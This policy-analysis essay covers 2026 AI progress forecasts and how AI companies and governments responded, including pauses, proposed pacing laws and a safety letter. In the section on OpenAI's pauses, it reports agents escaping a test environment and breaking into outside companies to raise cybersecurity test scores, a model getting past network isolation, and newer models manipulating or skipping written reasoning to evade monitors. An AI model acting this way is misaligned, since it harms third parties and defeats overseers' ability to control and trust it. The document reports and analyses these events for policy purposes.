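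By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a method that relied less on guessing which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledge that perhaps no finite time horizon does. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI multiplies programmers' speed, by estimating how quickly the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles. If programmers are now twice as fast, the next three doublings make them three, five and nine times as fast.

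This method starts from a quantity closer to the one that matters, but any error in the starting estimate carries through to the forecast. If programmers are really 1.5 times as fast but report in a survey that they are three times as fast, the estimated gain is 200% instead of 50%. That is four times too large, so the forecast skips two doublings. Surveys of staff at AI companies could easily be wrong by that much.

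It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, and the forecasters explain their changes unusually openly. But their dates moved by years in both directions within twelve months, so a company or government that planned around them would have had to change its plans repeatedly.

### Forecasts of slower progress

Naam argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tests that are too tidy to reflect real work. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that agents succeed at much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the "AI 2027" scenario would predict. If this is right, the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is widening, and forecasts that extend the benchmark trend become less accurate each month.

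These data have their own selection problem. As agents improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer tasks, which can hold down the success rate even if the agents would do much better on the tasks they were given last spring. Naam also uses little evidence from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. His argument is strong against forecasts that people will soon be unnecessary, but weaker against the claim that agents already speed up research, since even unreliable agents can save time.

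Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI won't destroy the world any time soon") quotes Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. Murray expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay complete social change, and thinks AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like "AI 2027" to come true. Even if AI progressed rapidly inside a company, hospitals, factories and ministries could still take years to change how they work.

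### The case for broad use

If AI's value comes mainly from its use throughout the economy, automated research is a weaker reason to race. A researcher at a frontier developer made this case to Field and colleagues. AI companies know a great deal about AI but much less about other fields, so they have strong incentives to sell their models to people who know those fields instead of trying to automate all that work themselves. An engineering firm can find uses for an agent that nobody at the AI company would have thought of.

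A startup founder said that holding back a model is expensive because developers have to raise enormous sums each year and show investors that revenue is growing. A professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in an intelligence explosion.

Events in 2025 gave this view some support. Revenue grew slightly faster than "AI 2027" had predicted, while AI contributed less to research than predicted. Customers found uses for agents before the agents could do much of the research.

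Another participant argued that companies gain more by using computing power for research than by selling it. Computing power that costs $100,000 might do work that a company would otherwise pay researchers $1 million to do. The company should then use its chips internally unless customers would pay more than $1 million for the same computing power. But the advantage shrinks as the company adds agents and they move on to less promising ideas. At some point, selling the next hour of computing power brings in more than using it, so a company would probably do both.

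A lead in AI is worth more if most of the value comes from automated research than if it comes from broad use. If broad use matters most, a company a few months behind in automated research can still win customers with a cheaper or more convenient product, and a country can gain more by helping its firms adopt AI than by reaching the next model first. If automated research speeds up progress severalfold, the follower's products could soon be too far behind to compete. Revenue alone is not enough to tell which case holds, because customers also pay for better models, which agents increasingly help to build.

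## What companies and governments have done

In the second half of 2026, some AI companies had to decide how much speed to give up for safety. A company can publicly call for caution while working as fast as before. A pause, a late release or heavy spending on monitoring is better evidence of caution, because it can let rivals catch up.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI restricted its own research three times between July and October:

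| Period | What prompted the restriction | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure | A computing service used for training, temporarily; reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks |
| From 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking ability | Work with Astra outside the most secure research environments |
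| 20 September to 1 October | An internal research model had got past network isolation | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |

The dates of the last pause come from unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) ("Anthropic and OpenAI models in development are too powerful to control, and staff fear they cannot release them safely").

Much of OpenAI's research continued during the first two rounds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could restart. Some resumed under tighter controls, and safety research had priority for moving to the new environments. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models tested the new safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold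 while the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after limiting work on it. Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that this version had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised behaviour.

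Monitoring is a more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, so the same chips can run about 17% fewer agents. If agents supplied all of a company's research labour, and labour and computing power could partly replace each other, with labour counting for a third, research effort would fall by only about 6%. Before July, OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to every training run in which models used tools, and it accepted this fairly modest burden only after a serious incident.

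### Where the chips went

OpenAI also published figures on how it used its chips after restricting Astra. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, from a level that the July restrictions had already lowered. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Such a small percentage rise could offset most of the fall because the other models already used about three times as much computing power. The three figures imply that, for every 1,000 chips used in the workloads OpenAI analysed before the restriction, the number used for Astra-class models fell from about 255 to 104. The number used for other models rose from 745 to 873, so the total fell by about 2%, to 977.

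The restriction therefore greatly reduced the use of a model that OpenAI could not yet secure, but it hardly reduced the computing power used for research. Some of that research was probably less valuable. Nobody has published how much a chip working on another model contributed relative to one working on Astra, but if it contributed half as much, the total contribution would have fallen by about 14%.

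The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses the shift to other models to judge what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning, and the use of other models might have grown anyway. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution, and that researchers reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

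Limiting one model is a weak way to slow a company that has other models to work on. Slowing one company is likewise a weak way to slow research as a whole, because its rivals keep their own chips and may win its customers. To slow the whole field, a rule would have to cover the risky activity at every company and affect what developers do with the chips it frees. OpenAI also thinks that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use the freed chips.

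### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

In August, Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in slowing down. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it had slowed down too.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Anthropic also bars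 any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of caution than a pause after a break-in, which a company might need anyway to repair its systems. It also went further than Anthropic had promised. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company had said earlier in the year that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

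Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the industry's recent pace, six weeks of progress adds about 1.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5.4 Pro took first place in March with a lead of only 1.1 points. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up a tenth to a quarter of that lead. Anthropic could easily lose its place among American companies, but the risk to the country's position is much smaller.

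However, the delay applies only to pretraining. In the meantime, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and use the chips for other research. Anthropic loses sales by holding back releases, but its researchers can still use a new model after 14 days. Amodei also calls the measures experiments, and Anthropic could end them.

While Anthropic waited, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, so customers who wanted a new frontier model could still get one. Outsiders cannot see what Google tested or held back, so the launches do not show that it was less careful than Anthropic.

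### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 by 29 July (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison).

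The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, and argued that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* quotes another signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who warned that the approach works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

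Signing carried little risk, especially for employees whose chief executive had also signed, and did not commit any company to anything. The letter is still useful evidence of how insiders see the race. Many of them apparently want a slower pace if others slow down too, a preference that fits a Stag Hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less clear how many of their colleagues agree, because people who did not sign may have been opposed, indifferent or busy.

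The agreement also hides differences over what "pacing" means, since people with different versions in mind could sign the same letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a looser version in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Companies would move chips and staff away from the most dangerous kinds of automated research, but AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

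### Pachocki's call for voluntary slowdowns

Pachocki went further than the letter in an essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would be common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce them.

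Pachocki's main worry was that monitoring is getting harder. Developers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any. He therefore expects the pace of AI progress to be limited more and more by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, better monitoring could become a competitive advantage, because a company that can supervise its agents could use them more widely without taking on more risk.

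Pachocki also thought the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument has some force if attackers will soon have similar models, and the best open-weight models are only months behind in hacking. But that is a reason to use existing agents for defence first. It justifies training a stronger model only if the existing ones are not good enough and the company can control the new one.

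### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and the industry jointly regulate the pace of AI development, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

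Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation on 30 November. He wants the rules to apply only to frontier developers:

| Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | A company could satisfy the rule without revealing its real problems |
| Mandatory outside tests, with power to block training, internal use or release | The law has to say which results are bad enough to block a model |
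| Evaluators inside every frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's | Companies also want to protect their trade secrets |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one | Somebody has to define "much more capable" |
| Capability thresholds that a company may cross only if safety has improved enough | Amodei suggests no values |

The first three difficulties come largely from Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports regulation but doubts that these rules would be strong enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one for its own use. He also thinks evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

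The waiting period would affect automated research most directly. If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a company that waits 90 days to use it makes 90 days of progress at the old pace instead of 135. Making up the missing 45 days of progress takes 30 days at the new pace, so the rule sets the company back by 30 days. If the model would make research three times as fast, the setback is 60 days. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would set it back about five days in the first case and nine in the second.

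The rule would therefore be a small burden while AI speeds up research only slightly, and the burden would grow as AI speeds it up more. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The rule would also set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which would limit how much automated research could accelerate progress.

A company could try to avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its waiting period. But the regulator would have no power over developers in other countries, who would have time to catch up unless they accepted a similar rule.

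Amodei still opposes a complete pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers a slowdown insufficient. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, take a position in between and want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could cross each limit only after proving that their safeguards work.

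### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford. Sacks argued that the fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

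That objection is weak against the plan as Amodei describes it, because small companies would be exempt. It is stronger for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it earned as much as Anthropic. The waiting period, by contrast, would most burden the companies whose new models speed up research the most, which are likely to be the leaders.

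In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks had by contrast told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also thought they had commercial reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their agents could expose them to enormous lawsuits and because customers prefer models that behave predictably.

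The later pauses proved Sacks right that companies can slow down without a law. They do not show that voluntary action is enough, since Google kept releasing models. Sacks also seems to think that a wider voluntary pause could do harm. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* reports that he told CBS News the day after his post that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development". The two statements are consistent only if he meant a limited slowdown when he told the companies to go ahead.

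Anthropic has commercial reasons both for and against slowing down. A slower race would save it some of the billions of dollars it spends on training, and a rule that binds everyone could help it stay ahead, but slowing down alone could let rivals overtake it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting a company that is winning the race, and was then preparing to sell shares, decide how fast everyone should go. Critics of regulation have commercial interests too. For example, Brivael Le Pogam, who warned that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules, co-founded an AI video startup.

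Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, when its models were far less capable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that the company's leaders were sincere. The six-week delay supports that view, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that its rivals did not have to share.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives critics better evidence. It would have overridden some state laws and required the government to get a court's approval to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and would revise the text. He added that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*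 that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding any state law. The November outline is stricter and would let states go further than federal law. Whether Anthropic lobbies for the stricter version will be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November, Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise that would give customers limited access for business, science or mathematics.

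Using a model only internally protects the public from some kinds of misuse but leaves the company exposed to its own agents. The July break-ins happened during internal testing. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

It could also widen the leader's advantage, since rivals could not rent the model or train on its answers. Willison's proposal would do the reverse, barring only the leader from using the top model for AI research. The Rundown AI points out that even a later release would not immediately cancel out the experience the company's researchers had gained in the meantime. The company would also lose revenue, which could eventually leave it with less money for chips.

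Secrecy makes a pause hard for rivals to interpret. If a company releases nothing for six months, it may have stopped training, or it may be using a much better model in-house. A competitor that fears the second possibility has a reason to speed up, even if the company has stopped training.

Governments also have trouble seeing what companies are developing internally. Sacks conceded in his September post that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories, yet he was advising the president on whether their fears were justified. Fist and colleagues worry that a widening gap between internal and public models could shift the balance of power by giving a company large economic advantages, or an edge in hacking and persuasion, before anyone outside knows.

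### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown and said the United States had to keep its lead over China. On 29 September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The government does run a 30-day early-access programme, which Fist and colleagues describe as a way to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the same models.

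Companies have asked for more than that. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. Like Anthropic's proposals, this request commits the company to little until there is a specific bill to support or oppose.

China's state-run *Global Times*, part of the Communist Party's newspaper group, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge was easy to make because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States continued to restrict Chinese access to chips. A newspaper's reaction is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept in private talks, particularly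 if an agreement limited both countries equally.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, so Britain has less to lose from such a pact than the United States or China. This may make Britain a more acceptable mediator, but it also cannot slow the race by restraining its own companies. The principle would need much more detail to affect the pace of research, because OpenAI and Anthropic already say that people control their research, and both use agents to speed it up.

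### Proposals for automated AI research

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations that they think would be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. They found reasonable evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence of how much this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. They therefore oppose an immediate slowdown and suggest a conditional rule, under which the government would identify in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, protective measures or services for customers.

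This plan addresses the substitution OpenAI observed because it covers where the chips go as well as where they come from. It would be difficult to enforce because much safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could relabel ordinary development as safety work. Selling more AI services would spread the benefits, but it would also bring in money for the next model and give other developers better agents for their own research.

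Other recommendations would help the government find out what is happening. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to report incidents and explain how they manage the risks of automated research. They would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. They also propose building a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing, which would address the main obstacle to an agreement with a rival state. The centre would take time to build and would not reveal what happens in other data centres.

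The list also includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on American models' outputs. Fist and colleagues combine these with joint safety guidelines developed through existing US-China talks. The restrictions could give American companies more time for safety work by widening their lead, but they could also persuade China that the guidelines are meant to keep it behind. China has more reason to accept verification if it expects limits on both sides than if it expects to remain short of chips whatever it agrees to.

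In a RAND paper on automated research, Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work across many possible rates of progress. They found gaps in what developers report and in the security of developers' research agents. Regular reporting and stricter limits on what agents can access could help close these gaps, and would be useful whether progress accelerates or stalls.

Both measures have drawbacks. Restricting what agents can access makes them less useful, and detailed reports could help competitors unless companies submitted them confidentially to a regulator. A standard metric would also tempt companies to improve the number without changing the behavior it is meant to track. If the law counted only experiments that agents run without help, for example, a company could stay below a threshold by having an employee approve each one with a click.
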